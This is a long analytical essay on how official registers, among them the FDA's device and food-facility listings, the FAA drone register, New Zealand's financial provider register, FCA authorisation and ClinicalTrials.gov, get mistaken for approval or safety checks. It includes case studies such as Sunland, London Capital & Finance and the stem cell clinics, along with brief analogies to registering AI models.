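People who write about devices for a living can also give "FDA registered" more meaning than it has. *Regulatory, Legal, and Market Aspects of Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring*, a 2021 scholarly review, states that devices can be "FDA Registered", "FDA Cleared" or "FDA Approved", depending on their risk class. *What to Look for in Red Light Therapy*, a March 2026 buyers' guide, has a similar table that defines "FDA-registered" devices as those exempt from clearance. The guide sensibly advises readers to prefer cleared devices and to look them up.

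Neither work treats registration as approval, but both wrongly take it to mean that a device is in the lowest grade, since makers of pacemakers have to register too. Readers might infer from the phrase "FDA registered" that the FDA has judged a product to be low-risk. The San Diego firm's red light wrap shows why that inference is dangerous, because the firm itself put the wrap in the exempt category and the FDA later rejected that choice.

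Buyers of AI health software face the same problem, and they may expect too much even of a device that the FDA has reviewed. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 study, covered every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved up to December 2025 and reported that researchers had tested only three for their effect on patients' outcomes. Clearance can rest on similarity to an older product, so the lack of testing isn't a sign that companies broke the rules. An AI therapy app that its maker has only registered and listed has not had even this review.

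### Whether the register shares the blame

One could blame all of this on dishonest sellers. The FDA does not claim that registration means approval, and its rule against implying so is almost fifty years old. A seller willing to print "FDA approved" on an unreviewed test can lie without a register, and Wellness Matrix began with that claim. The register may even have helped the FDA to act. The agency sent copies of the maskshell.com letter to all three manufacturers and their American agents, whose details it presumably had from their registrations.

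This explains the worst cases well, but not everyone who spread the confusion was lying. Shaw-Dore and colleagues think some of the companies may not have known what registration meant. An importer who passed on a certificate in good faith could mislead a hospital as effectively as a fraudster could. The register also gave dishonest sellers real numbers and database pages to display, so they did not have to invent everything.

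The rule is also slow, since the FDA has to find a misleading claim before it can object. Lawyers at AGG noted that the agency took a year to act against the issuers of certificates. By then, the first rush for masks was over. With the antibody tests, the FDA pursued companies that misused its list and also changed its own website, which suggests that the way an authority presents a list can be part of the problem.

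A registry could reduce the confusion by showing clearly in each entry whether anyone has reviewed the product. The FDA's public listings do this only in part. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the agency withholds a contract manufacturer's clearance or approval application number if publishing it would reveal a confidential business relationship.

The FDA directs shoppers who want to check a device's status to one database for cleared and approved devices, another for De Novo decisions, and a separate page for emergency authorizations. Neither a bedpan that is exempt from review nor a mask sold illegally without clearance would appear in any of them, so a shopper who finds nothing still has to work out whether the product needed a review.

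## Food plants registered with the FDA

The FDA's register of food plants began as a security measure. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which required food plants to register so that officials could find them quickly if contaminated food made people ill. Plants have had to register since December 2003. Officials also use the list to find plants to inspect, according to *FDA's Food Facility Registry* (2009), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the FDA's parent department.

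Plants in any country must register with the FDA if they make, process, pack or store food for people in the United States, though farms, restaurants and food shops are exempt. The registration lists the plant's address, phone number and trade names, contact details for its owner and any parent company, and the categories of food it handles. American plants must also give an emergency phone number, and foreign plants must name an agent in the United States. Someone then certifies that the details are true. None of the required details concerns hygiene or past violations.

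The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) let a plant register on the FDA's website at any hour but required it to do so before handling food. Like a new café in Haringey, the plant was therefore listed before anyone had inspected its work.

The FDA assigns each registered plant a number. Under section 1.242 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the number means the plant is registered and "does not in any way convey FDA's approval or endorsement" of the plant or its products. As with devices, private businesses sell registration services, and the FDA reminds plant operators that these businesses do not act on its behalf.

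Section 1.242 does not make it misbranding to imply approval, unlike the device rule and a similar rule for blood products, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration* in the Code of Federal Regulations. A seller of vitamins who hints at approval therefore does not break section 1.242, though more general laws against misleading labels and adverts may still apply. According to JD Supra, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices American advertising, covers misstatements about FDA approval in its guidance on health products.

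### Renewal and suspension

Plants originally did not have to renew their registrations. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011, made them renew every two years, between October and December of each even-numbered year. The current window closes on 31 December 2026. According to FDA's *Amendments to Registration of Food Facilities*, every registration must now include an assurance that the plant will let the FDA inspect it. Renewal should help the agency remove closed plants from the list, but it doesn't require an inspection, and some plants have renewed more than once without one.

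The Act also gave the FDA power to suspend a registration. Keller and Heckman's *FDA Suspends Sunland Inc.'s Food Facility Registration* sets out the legal test. There must be a reasonable probability that the food will cause serious harm or death to people or animals. The plant must also have been responsible for the danger, or have packed, received or held the food when it knew or had reason to know of it.

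The FDA first used this power on 26 November 2012, against Sunland, a New Mexico company that was the country's largest organic peanut butter processor. *FDA suspends operations at peanut butter plant* (Jalonick, 2012) reports that Sunland's peanut butter had made 41 people in 20 states ill, most of them children. FDA officials then found Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, in many places in the plant. They also reviewed the company's own test records, and according to an FDA statement in the Latin Times, 11 lots of nut butter had tested positive for Salmonella between June 2009 and September 2012.

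Carvajal and Fleder (2012) explain in *In a FSMA First, FDA Suspends a Food Facility's Registration* that the order stopped Sunland from selling food from the plant, even within New Mexico, until the FDA reinstated the registration. Registration had become something like a licence for Sunland, because the company could not trade without it and an official had judged the plant unfit. But the suspension came nearly two months after a recall of more than 200 peanut butter products. Until the suspension, Sunland could truthfully have called itself FDA-registered, presumably even during the three years in which its own tests were finding Salmonella.

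A buyer can therefore infer from a current registration that the FDA has not suspended the plant. This is somewhat useful, but it rules out only plants that the agency has already linked to a serious danger.

### Wrong phone numbers and closed plants

The inspector general's audit tested how well the register served its original purpose. The auditors identified 141 plants in the supply chains of 40 food products they had bought for an earlier study. In the summer of 2008 they interviewed managers responsible for 130 of the plants and compared the answers with the register.

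Seven of the 130 plants (5%) were not registered, and two more had changed owners without cancelling the old registration. Sixty-two (48%) had entered inaccurate information or failed to update it. The auditors found wrong contact details for 30 plants, wrong emergency phone numbers for 26, wrong owner details for 20 and wrong parent company details for 14. Seven plants had registered more than once. Some had listed an emergency contact who no longer worked there, or whom the manager had never heard of.

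Carelessness explains much of this. Managers at 67 of the plants did not know the rules, and most of them did not realise they had to report changes within 60 days.

The auditors did not choose the plants at random, so the 48% is not an estimate for the whole register. It also includes errors as minor as an outdated trade name. The 26 wrong emergency numbers, 20% of the sample, matter more because officials might need to call them during an outbreak. When the FDA checked 400 American plants in 2006, it found a similar share, 18.5%, with a wrong emergency phone number, fax number or email address.

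Of the 130 plants, 123 were registered, so a shopper could learn almost nothing about a plant's hygiene from its registration. The worked example where every system registers is similar.

Food Safety Magazine reports that the register had grown to 440,000 plants by 2012, although the FDA had originally expected about 420,000. Many plants had failed to make the required updates, so outdated entries may explain some of the excess, but the estimate could also have been too low.

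Compulsory renewal has not made the FDA's lists of registered plants fully accurate. *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (HHS OIG, 2025) found that the FDA had tried to inspect 3,237 permanently closed plants between 2017 and 2023. The FDA acknowledged that the lists still had inaccuracies, and blamed its own limited enforcement powers and companies that ignore the registration rules. It keeps a second inventory, which includes some plants that never registered or let their registration lapse, and uses both to decide where to send inspectors.

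### The wait for an inspector

The 2011 Act requires the FDA to inspect high-risk American plants at least once every three years and others at least once every five. The agency considers the type of food and the plant's record when deciding which plants are high-risk. It reads the Act as requiring 19,200 inspections of foreign plants a year.

GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, found that the FDA missed its targets for inspecting American food plants in every fiscal year from 2018 to 2023, though it came close in the first two years, before the pandemic. In 2021 it did not inspect 49% of the high-risk plants due for inspection and nearly 74% of the others. Officials told GAO that their main difficulty was a shortage of investigators. In July 2024 the agency had 432 investigators, only 20 of whom specialised in foreign inspections.

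Each interval in the table is the number of plants divided by the number inspected each year. The American figures use HHS OIG's counts, with inspections averaged over 2022 and 2023. The foreign figures are GAO's, averaged over 2018 to 2023.

| Type of plant | Number of plants | Legal target | Inspected per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, high-risk | about 22,000 | every 3 years | 4,326 | about 5 years |
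| American, other | about 53,000 | every 5 years | 5,913 | about 9 years |
| Foreign | about 125,000 | 19,200 a year | 917 | about 136 years |

The FDA inspected 13.5% of all American food plants in 2023, a rate of about one visit per plant every seven years. Among high-risk plants that were open throughout 2021 to 2023, 26% had no inspection in those three years. Among other plants that were open throughout 2019 to 2023, 34% had none in those five years.

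GAO's figures include attempted inspections, in which the investigator arrived but could not inspect, perhaps because the plant was closed that day. These made up nearly a third of the American inspections that the FDA counted towards its targets. FDA officials defend these visits as a way of keeping the inventory up to date, and told GAO that they generally plan to return within a year. But HHS OIG found that 88% of the 8,732 seasonal or temporarily closed plants that the FDA had tried to inspect since 2017 had received no physical inspection afterwards. Some of the attempts were too recent for investigators to have had much time to return, but this can't account for most of the total.

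FDA officials consider the foreign target unrealistic. In a 2023 analysis, the agency put the best number at 4,695 foreign inspections a year, alongside its other safety programmes, but officials said they lacked the staff for that too. WCBI's *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026) reports that the agency carried out just under 1,000 foreign inspections in 2025.

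Inspections may also become shorter. *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) describes a pilot programme of one-day visits. Former officials told Perrone that these visits were not equivalent to traditional inspections, which can take a week or more to document serious problems.

In 2023, inspectors found serious violations at only 56 of the 10,151 American plants they inspected, or 0.6%, so most people who trust a registered plant probably come to no harm. But the share was 1.8% in 2017, and HHS OIG could not tell whether plants had become cleaner or investigators were reporting less, so it asked the FDA to find out. It also calculated that the FDA did not reinspect the plant within six months after 91% of serious violations, but the FDA disputes this calculation. HHS OIG lists all four of its recommendations as not yet carried out, with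 an update due in January 2027.

### "Made in an FDA-registered facility"

Dietary supplements count as food under American law, so the plants that make them belong on this register. If "made in an FDA-registered facility" is true, the plant's owner has filed the paperwork and agreed to allow inspections, but an inspector may never have come. The phrase covers only the plant that made the finished product, not the businesses that grew or processed the ingredients.

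According to the review *Nutrivigilance*, the FDA has no legal authority to approve supplements for safety and effectiveness, and companies can sell many of them without first notifying the agency.

Many Americans believe that the FDA approves dietary supplements. In a June 2021 online survey of more than 2,000 adults, reported by Medical Xpress, 52% of supplement users thought that the FDA had declared most supplements safe and effective. Citeline's *Amway Survey Shows US Consumers Commonly Believe Supplements Have Premarket Approval* describes a poll in which 47% thought that the FDA approves supplements before they go on sale. *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use* reviews research on American military personnel, in which 38% of users believed that the law requires proof of safety for every supplement. Some people in focus groups trusted supplements because they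 thought the FDA approved the labels.

Some people underestimate the checks. In a survey by the trade association CHPA, 53% thought that supplements were regulated in the same way as over-the-counter drugs, but 27% thought they were not regulated at all (NutraIngredients, *CHPA survey*, 2025). Those 27% might learn something true from the phrase "FDA-registered facility", since the FDA does regulate the plant.

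These surveys show that belief in FDA approval is widespread, but they did not cover the phrase "FDA-registered". People could have picked up the belief from drug adverts, or from assuming that shops would not be allowed to sell anything dangerous. Someone who already holds it will probably take "FDA-registered" as confirmation, so the phrase could strengthen the mistake without having caused it.

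The closest experimental evidence concerns a different kind of label statement. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) randomly assigned 4,403 American adults to see different labels for fish oil and for a fictional supplement. Those who saw a phrase such as "heart health" were more likely to believe that the product prevented or treated heart conditions. Shoppers evidently read more into a short, vague phrase than it is supposed to mean. A researcher could test "made in an FDA-registered facility" by showing people otherwise identical bottles with and without the phrase and asking what the FDA had checked.

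### Salmonella in moringa capsules

Moringa is a plant whose powdered leaves are sold as a supplement. In July 2026 the CDC declared over a Salmonella outbreak that investigators had traced to several moringa products. Beach (2026) reports in *Outbreak traced to moringa leaf powder declared over* that it infected 131 people. It was one of five such outbreaks, four of them since 2025. In *Moringa and Salmonella*, the food-poisoning lawyer Marler (2026) counts 219 confirmed illnesses and 59 hospital admissions across the five outbreaks.

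Any American plant that packed or stored these capsules for the companies selling them would normally have had to register. If they did, the contaminated powder went through registered plants on its way to customers. Registration could not have stopped it, because a plant can register without testing any ingredients.

The register may have been more useful once people fell ill. Investigators who know which company sold a product can look up the company's plants and contacts. To find out where the powder came from and which other products contain it, they then need companies' purchase and shipping records.

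One recall shows the difference between registration and a safety check. In June 2026, Total Nutrition of Deer Park, New York, expanded its recall of moringa capsules to more lots. *Recall of TNVitamins and Doctor's Pride Moringa Expanded* (Larsen, 2026) reports that a supply-chain investigation had linked those lots to the raw material behind the original recall. Officials had closed their outbreak investigation but reopened it after discovering that the company's capsules might carry the outbreak strain. Across the five outbreaks, Marler notes, the government has publicly named the powder's supplier only twice.

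Tracing food is difficult even when the plants are known. HHS OIG testified in 2009 that its staff had bought 40 grocery items and could trace only 5 of them through every stage back to the farm or the border. Many plants had not kept records of individual lots, some products had no lot information on the label, and some plants had mixed raw food from many sources. The 2011 Act called for a rule to help identify the source of outbreaks, but GAO found in 2024 that the FDA still had no final plan for implementing it.

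## Drones registered with the US Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps a register of small drones. Officials use it, like the list of food plants, to find the person responsible when something goes wrong. But food plants register so that they can sell food, while the typical drone owner is a hobbyist with nothing to sell. Drones may therefore show whether people are less likely to mistake registration for a safety check when nobody profits from advertising it.

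### A form and five dollars

The FAA's *Part 48—Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) requires owners to register small drones, those under 55 pounds (25 kg), before they fly. Drones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less are exempt only if they are flown as a hobby.

To register a drone, the owner gives the FAA a name, an address, an email address, a phone number and the drone's make and model. Registration costs $5 and lasts three years. A business registers each drone separately, while a hobbyist's single registration covers every drone they own and fly for fun. The FAA issues the registration once the owner completes the form. Nobody inspects the drone or asks whether the owner can fly it, and a 13-year-old can register. The owner must mark the registration number legibly on the outside of the drone.

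To renew, the owner only has to confirm or correct the details. *§ 48.100 Registration*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), lists events that end a work drone's registration early, such as the drone being scrapped or the owner dying or losing US citizenship. The list does not include a crash that leaves the drone repairable. eCFR's *§ 48.120 Invalid registration* gives the grounds for treating a registration as invalid from the start, which also concern ownership and eligibility, not safety.

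Unlike the SEC and the FDA, the FAA issues a certificate, called a Certificate of Aircraft Registration. A customer could easily take that title as a sign of approval. Under Part 48, registration is not evidence of ownership in a court dispute over who owns the drone. But Part 48 has no equivalent of the FDA's statement that registration does not denote approval, perhaps because the FAA did not expect anyone to think it did.

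### Who checks the pilot and the aircraft

A roofer who wants to photograph customers' roofs with a drone must do more than register it. The FAA's main rules for commercial drones, Part 107, also require a remote pilot certificate, which a new pilot must pass a knowledge test to get. *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018), a court opinion upholding the rules, explains that the pilot must normally keep the drone in sight too. A hobbyist doesn't need the certificate but must pass a separate safety test, which, like the knowledge test, examines the person rather than the drone.

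Most drones that need registration must also have Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity and location by radio. The FAA calls it a "digital license plate". The maker declares to the FAA that its equipment meets the Remote ID requirements. This declaration covers the broadcast, so it isn't evidence that the motors are reliable.

For conventional aircraft, the FAA's airworthiness certification addresses that kind of question. The two basic requirements, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), are that the aircraft matches a design the FAA has approved and is in condition for safe flight. The FAA does not require this certification for small drones. Instead, the roofer has to inspect the drone before flying it. GAO's *Drones* (2024) reports, however, that the FAA has awarded some delivery drones type certification, which means the agency has approved the design of the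 aircraft and all its component parts.

Flights beyond the pilot's sight also need more than registration. The FAA has identified a general risk of collision on such flights, partly because of the limits of current technology, and has been approving them case by case. In November 2026, for example, it authorised the company Skyways to fly a drone from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*). According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), the agency has certified seven drone operators under its rules for air carriers.

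In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. President Trump had ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, but the FAA missed that date, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Congress set a later deadline of 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the final text, which it had held since July. The most disputed provision would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones.

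A drone's registration therefore gives very little information about which of these checks the drone or its pilot has passed. The register can include the roofer's drone, a certified delivery drone and a teenager's toy drone.

### The hobbyist who refused to register

The FAA gave more than one purpose for registration. Its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), the rule that created the scheme, presented it as a simpler way to comply with an existing law requiring all aircraft to be registered before they fly. When a hobbyist challenged the rule in court, the agency also argued that registration served the goal of improving aviation safety.

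The hobbyist, John Taylor, lived in the Washington area and argued his own case. He relied on a 2012 Act in which Congress said the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The Act defined model aircraft to include recreational drones flown within the pilot's sight.

Writing for a federal appeals court in *Taylor v. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) agreed with Taylor. The FAA had argued that it was only starting to enforce the old registration law against hobbyists. The court replied that this was a new rule about model aircraft, which the Act prohibited, because it imposed fees, paperwork and possible prison time on people who previously had no obligations to the agency. The court accepted that registration might help safety "to some degree", but this could not override the text of the Act.

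The judges therefore did not have to decide what registration was for, but in a footnote they distinguished registration from safe flying. The 2012 Act still let the FAA take action against hobbyists who endangered other aircraft. The court observed that this power was tied to safety and did not allow the agency to enforce a registration requirement.

About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time of the ruling, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly*. For a while, hobbyists did not have to register, but the FAA still encouraged all drone operators to do so, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*. Later in 2017, Congress restored the requirement in a defence act. The clause, which Rupprecht Law reproduces, put the FAA's rules back into effect without making registration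 a safety check.

### Can officials find the owner?

Friedman's taxi number works because the passenger sits in the cab and can read it. A bystander is unlikely to be able to read a number on a small drone a few hundred feet up. An FAA inspector who has the drone can look for the number, but often nobody recovers the drone.

GAO's 2019 audit shows how much this limited the register. Inspectors at 11 FAA district offices told the auditors they could not continue an investigation without identifying the operator, but they had no direct access to the drone register. They had to ask one of about 15 special agents, who also worked with police forces across the country. In seven of the offices, inspectors said police generally gave them the most useful information, and one office explained that police reports typically already identified the operator.

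From October 2015 to October 2018, FAA inspectors recorded about 5,500 drone "occurrences" and completed about 570 actions, most of them educational measures such as counselling. These figures don't show how often a registration number led inspectors to an operator, because the occurrences include general enquiries and sightings that nobody could verify, and inspectors could also get evidence from the police or from videos on social media. FAA staff had to compile part of the data with keyword searches because one of the agency's databases did not record the type of aircraft.

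Remote ID was supposed to help by letting people on the ground receive a drone's identity by radio. The broadcast can also show where the operator is or where the drone took off. But police who pick up the signal still need the register to learn the owner's name, and GAO found in 2024 that they could not search it themselves. They had to contact one of 25 special agents, who typically replied within 48 hours, while many small drones can stay in the air for only 20 to 30 minutes. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this said relying on an agent would significantly delay their response.

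The FAA was developing a system to give police faster access, and the Department of Homeland Security was developing an app to connect to it, but neither had a timetable. The FAA had also told GAO in 2019 that it planned to let its own inspectors see registration details, but it had not finished doing so by early 2024.

These delays matter less in an investigation that lasts weeks. The register may also be useful despite them, since an owner who knows that officials can trace the drone may fly more carefully. Neither effect is easy to see in counts of enforcement actions.

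The register can only identify owners who have registered, and the published totals do not show what share of owners have done so. The FAA estimated that there were about 1.5 million small drones in the country in 2018, but dividing the 760,000 registered hobbyists by that figure would not give a compliance rate, because a hobbyist may own several drones and the estimate includes commercial ones. In 2023 the agency estimated that there were about 727,000 commercial and 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of 2022. It based those estimates on registration data, so using them to calculate how many owners had failed to register would be circular.

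### Does a registered drone look safer?

GAO's audits contain one example of officials drawing a conclusion from a drone's registration. Justice Department officials said that Remote ID might help the FBI tell registered drones with a known operator from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. This inference is about the operator's intentions, not the drone's safety, and it could be reasonable, because someone planning a crime has a good reason not to give the FAA their address.

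People can still easily take this inference too far. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 harmless drones and 10 malicious ones fly near stadiums in a year, and that 95% of the harmless drones are registered but only 20% of the malicious ones are. Of the 508 unregistered drones, 8 are malicious, or about 1 in 64. The share among all the drones is about 1 in 1,000, so it makes sense to check the unregistered ones first, even though nearly all of them belong to harmless owners who failed to register. Among the registered drones, only about 1 in 4,750 is malicious, but that figure doesn't measure how many have a cracked rotor or a careless pilot.

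Members of the public have fewer opportunities to misread a drone's registration, because the FAA does not generally make owners' details public. Someone worried about a drone over their garden cannot look up its owner and be reassured by an official-looking entry, as a victim of a sham investment adviser could. The FAA withholds the details to protect owners' privacy and security. This is sensible for a database full of home addresses, especially since *FAA Lacks Sufficient Security Controls and Contingency Planning for Its DroneZone System* (2020), an audit republished by sUAS News, found weaknesses in how the agency protected it.

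Drone sellers also have less to gain from registration. A mask maker can put "FDA registered" on the box because the maker holds the registration. A drone's registration belongs to its owner and ends when the drone changes owners, so a shop cannot sell a drone already registered to the customer. Businesses that fly drones for customers, like the roofer, could advertise their registration, but their pilot certificate is a better selling point because it required a test.

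People may misread a status more often when it has more commercial value, because sellers then show it to buyers and encourage a generous interpretation. Drones and the "FDA registered" masks both fit this hypothesis. An AI developer would be more like the mask maker, since it would register its own model and then sell access to it.

Other explanations fit the drone case equally well. People may rarely mistake the number for a safety check because they rarely see it. They may also think of it as being like a car's licence plate, which drivers know doesn't prove good driving. A less convincing explanation is that drone businesses don't advertise their registration because every lawful competitor is registered too. Supplement companies are in the same position, yet they advertise "FDA-registered" facilities.

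Alternatively, people may misread drone registration just as often, but the mistake may be less visible. Much of the evidence about advisers and medical devices comes from regulators who read misleading websites and filings. If drone businesses seldom advertise registration, regulators will have few adverts to object to, whatever the public believes. GAO's audits do not show what the public believes, because GAO set out to study enforcement and Remote ID.

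An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show each person one of three adverts for a roof survey, then ask what the FAA had checked and how much they would pay. The adverts would be identical except that one mentions an "FAA-registered drone", another mentions an "FAA-certificated pilot" and the third mentions neither. A second group could answer similar questions about an "FDA-registered" device. If people overestimated the checks about equally for the drone and the device, the word "registered" would probably mislead people by itself, and drone owners would just have less reason to use it. If they misread only the device, the licence-plate explanation would look stronger. To test the effect of commercial value directly, researchers would also need to compare people who had often seen a status advertised with people who had not.

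## Registers used for their official appearance

Some finance companies and medical clinics have joined official registers largely because being listed made them look respectable, a benefit few drone owners get from registering. New Zealand attracted so many such companies that it gave a regulator the power to remove them from its register.

### New Zealand's register of financial firms

Since December 2010, anyone who provides financial services in New Zealand has had to join the Financial Service Providers Register. Before then, officials had no comprehensive way to identify or monitor these providers, according to MBIE, the country's business ministry. New Zealand also needed a register to meet international recommendations against money laundering.

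The checks on entry were basic. *The Financial Service Providers Register*, a 2017 report by the country's market regulator, the Financial Markets Authority (FMA), calls them "negative-vetting" requirements. Directors and senior managers could not have recent criminal convictions or insolvencies, or any convictions at all for money laundering or terrorist financing. An applicant who met the requirements was entitled to join. For some services, such as running a crowdfunding platform, a firm also needed a licence from the FMA, which judged whether the firm could do the work and supervised it afterwards. The FMA did not license some other firms, including foreign exchange dealers.

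A foreign trading company could set up a New Zealand shell company to benefit from the country's reputation for sound law and little corruption. Until May 2015, the shell did not need a local director. The FMA learned to look for serviced offices with only administrative staff, local directors who knew little about the business, and websites that hid their owners.

One foreign owner's motive for buying a registered company is on record. The owner's agent in Singapore explained that the purchase gave the business "credibility because of FSP", meaning its status as a registered financial service provider. Clients had already heard about the registration. The motive of the sham American advisers, by contrast, is inferred from their false filings.

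Another company, Innovative Securities Limited, had 21,000 clients, mainly in eastern Europe and central Asia, and none in New Zealand. Its three employees in Auckland did only administrative work. When the FMA proposed to remove it from the register, the company argued that removal would damage its reputation abroad and could put it in default under some of its agreements.

Customers, especially those overseas, often contacted the FMA to ask what registration meant, and some foreign regulators had misunderstood it too. In a statement quoted by the journalist Vaughan, MBIE said that registration could help a firm face less scrutiny overseas. A light check in one country could therefore lead officials in other countries to check less.

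### Did removing firms reduce the misuse?

Registry staff began reviewing every application in 2013, and in 2014 the FMA gained the power to order removals and block applicants. In the three years to June 2017, the FMA examined 115 existing registrations. It ordered 69 firms removed, and another 21 left voluntarily, usually after the FMA explained why they did not need to register. Registry staff reviewed 1,956 applications in the same period. The FMA considered 93 that staff had found suspicious and allowed only 19 of those applicants to register.

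One of the removed firms, Vivier, worked from a small internal room in a suite of offices and had no New Zealand clients. It won its first appeal, but the Court of Appeal sided with the FMA, ruling that the FMA did not need evidence that Vivier's registration had misled anyone. Providing all or most of its services overseas could be enough to justify a firm's removal.

An agent for some of these companies objected, in remarks published by the news site interest.co.nz, that its clients had never claimed to hold a New Zealand licence. The agent had asked the FMA how the companies could avoid giving a false impression, and the FMA said only that it would judge each case separately. This is a fair complaint about a vague standard, but a firm that says nothing about licences can still benefit if customers misread its register entry.

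Misuse seems to have fallen. In the year to June 2015, the Financial Markets Authority received 510 complaints about registered firms that needed no licence. It received 356 the next year and 214 the year after. The complaints concerned 186 firms in the first year and 96 in the last. Almost half of the complaints were about firms that delayed or ignored customers' requests to withdraw money.

These figures may overstate the improvement. They cover firms on the register, so a firm that kept cheating customers after its removal could drop out of the count. Of 68 firms that the FMA had removed, 23 were still registered as New Zealand companies, according to interest.co.nz. The rule requiring a local director also took effect during this period, so the removals may not account for all of the improvement.

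Some firms found other ways to look registered. One business, which the FMA could not locate, issued numbers that closely resembled real registration numbers. Morgan DeVere kept claiming to be registered after losing its registration, despite official warnings. Scoop's *$40,000 fine in first FMA case of company abuse of the FSPR* describes the resulting prosecution, in which a court sentenced the company's New Zealand director to 75 hours of community service in 2019. The law the company broke covers only false claims of registration, not true claims used to mislead.

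### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) was a British company that sold bonds to the public, apparently to fund loans to businesses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator for financial firms, had authorised the company. After LCF collapsed in January 2019, the Treasury ordered an independent investigation of the FCA, led by the former judge Elizabeth Gloster.

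LCF had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 investors, or about £20,000 each, according to Gloster's *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation* (2020). In February 2020 its administrators estimated that investors might recover as little as 25% from its assets, a loss of about £178 million. Taxpayers later covered part of this through a £120 million compensation scheme, described in Bond Review's *London Capital and Finance bondholders to be bailed out*.

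The FCA checks firms before authorising them, and it can refuse. But authorisation covers a firm's regulated activities, and Gloster concluded that issuing these bonds was not one of them. LCF was authorised for other work that it did not carry out. In a business plan it sent to the FCA in October 2016, LCF gave its regulated revenue for 2015 and 2016 as £0. Almost all its income came from business that the FCA did not oversee.

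In November 2012, an internal paper at the FCA's predecessor had already warned of this halo effect, which it called "halo issues". FCA guidance said that a firm could name the FCA in an advert for an unregulated product only if it made clear that the product was unregulated. LCF repeatedly broke the advertising rules, and until late 2018 the FCA responded by asking it to correct each advert.

Investors who tried to check LCF could end up more confident in it. One looked it up on the FCA's public register and concluded "therefore they're FCA approved, therefore we are safe." The register carried no warning that authorised firms could sell unregulated products. The FCA's website for helping people avoid scams did not list LCF and referred visitors to the register. When investors phoned the FCA instead, staff sometimes reassured them that the bonds were reputable because LCF was authorised,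 and in a few cases wrongly said that the national compensation scheme covered the bonds.

LCF gained a second official status in November 2017, when the tax authority approved it to manage Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs), whose returns are tax-free. Sales rose significantly once it marketed its bonds as suitable for these accounts. The bonds did not meet the legal requirements, but responsibility for ISAs was split between the tax authority and the FCA, and neither had considered whether the bonds qualified.

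A substantial proportion of the bondholders who contacted the investigation said they would not have invested if the FCA had not regulated LCF. This is stronger evidence than a misleading website, because it comes from people who bought the bonds and lost money. But they were explaining their decisions after the collapse, and many hoped for compensation. LCF's interest rates and supposed tax benefits could also have persuaded them. Gloster concluded that authorisation gave LCF a "badge of respectability" and played a crucial role in attracting investors, but made no finding on whether the FCA's failures caused their losses.

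The FCA told the investigation that it had limited resources and had to set priorities. Gloster accepted this in general but not as an excuse in this case. One person had called the FCA at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns about LCF. In July 2018 a supervisor reviewed another caller's serious allegations and took no further action, noting that the allegations concerned unregulated activities.

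In 2021 MPs on the Treasury Committee concluded in *The Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* that the halo effect seemed inevitable as long as authorised firms also did unregulated business. They recommended that the FCA make such firms explain the risks to customers. An AI developer could benefit from a similar halo if a registry listed the company but had not examined the model it was selling.

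### Stem cell clinics on ClinicalTrials.gov

ClinicalTrials.gov, a database of medical studies run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had about 250,000 entries in 2017. Patients, their relatives and their friends account for 42% of its use, according to *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research*. The organisation behind a study enters the details and attests that the work complies with the relevant regulations. An official says in *Warning*, a 2016 KFF Health News investigation, that the site relies heavily on the honour system.

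The article follows a retired hospital administrator who was losing cartilage in her knees. She found a stem cell study in the database, phoned the clinic and learned that she would have to pay $14,000, a charge the entry had not mentioned. She refused, but other patients might not have known that most trials are free.

The clinic, StemGenex, said it charged for the treatment but not for the study, which only observed patients who had already paid. StemGenex told patients on its website that its registered studies gave it a "significant advantage" over centres whose studies were unregistered.

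In *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies*, the bioethicist Turner (2017) reported that many American businesses used ClinicalTrials.gov to recruit paying clients for unapproved stem cell treatments. Turner searched for stem cell studies with labels such as "patient-funded". According to *Pay-to-participate stem cell clinical trials, the ugly stepchild of ClinicalTrials.gov*, an article by California's stem cell agency, CIRM, Turner found seven studies by American companies with such labels and another 11 that charged patients without saying so in the entry.

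Eighteen studies are a tiny share of the database, but the true number could be higher because a search for "patient-funded" finds only sponsors who admit to charging. Even a few entries can do serious damage. Three women with an eye disease paid $5,000 each for a stem cell procedure at a Florida clinic and went legally blind. At least one had heard about it on ClinicalTrials.gov and thought she was joining a government-sanctioned study, the Daily Herald reports. Her case comes closer than most to showing that a misread listing caused harm.

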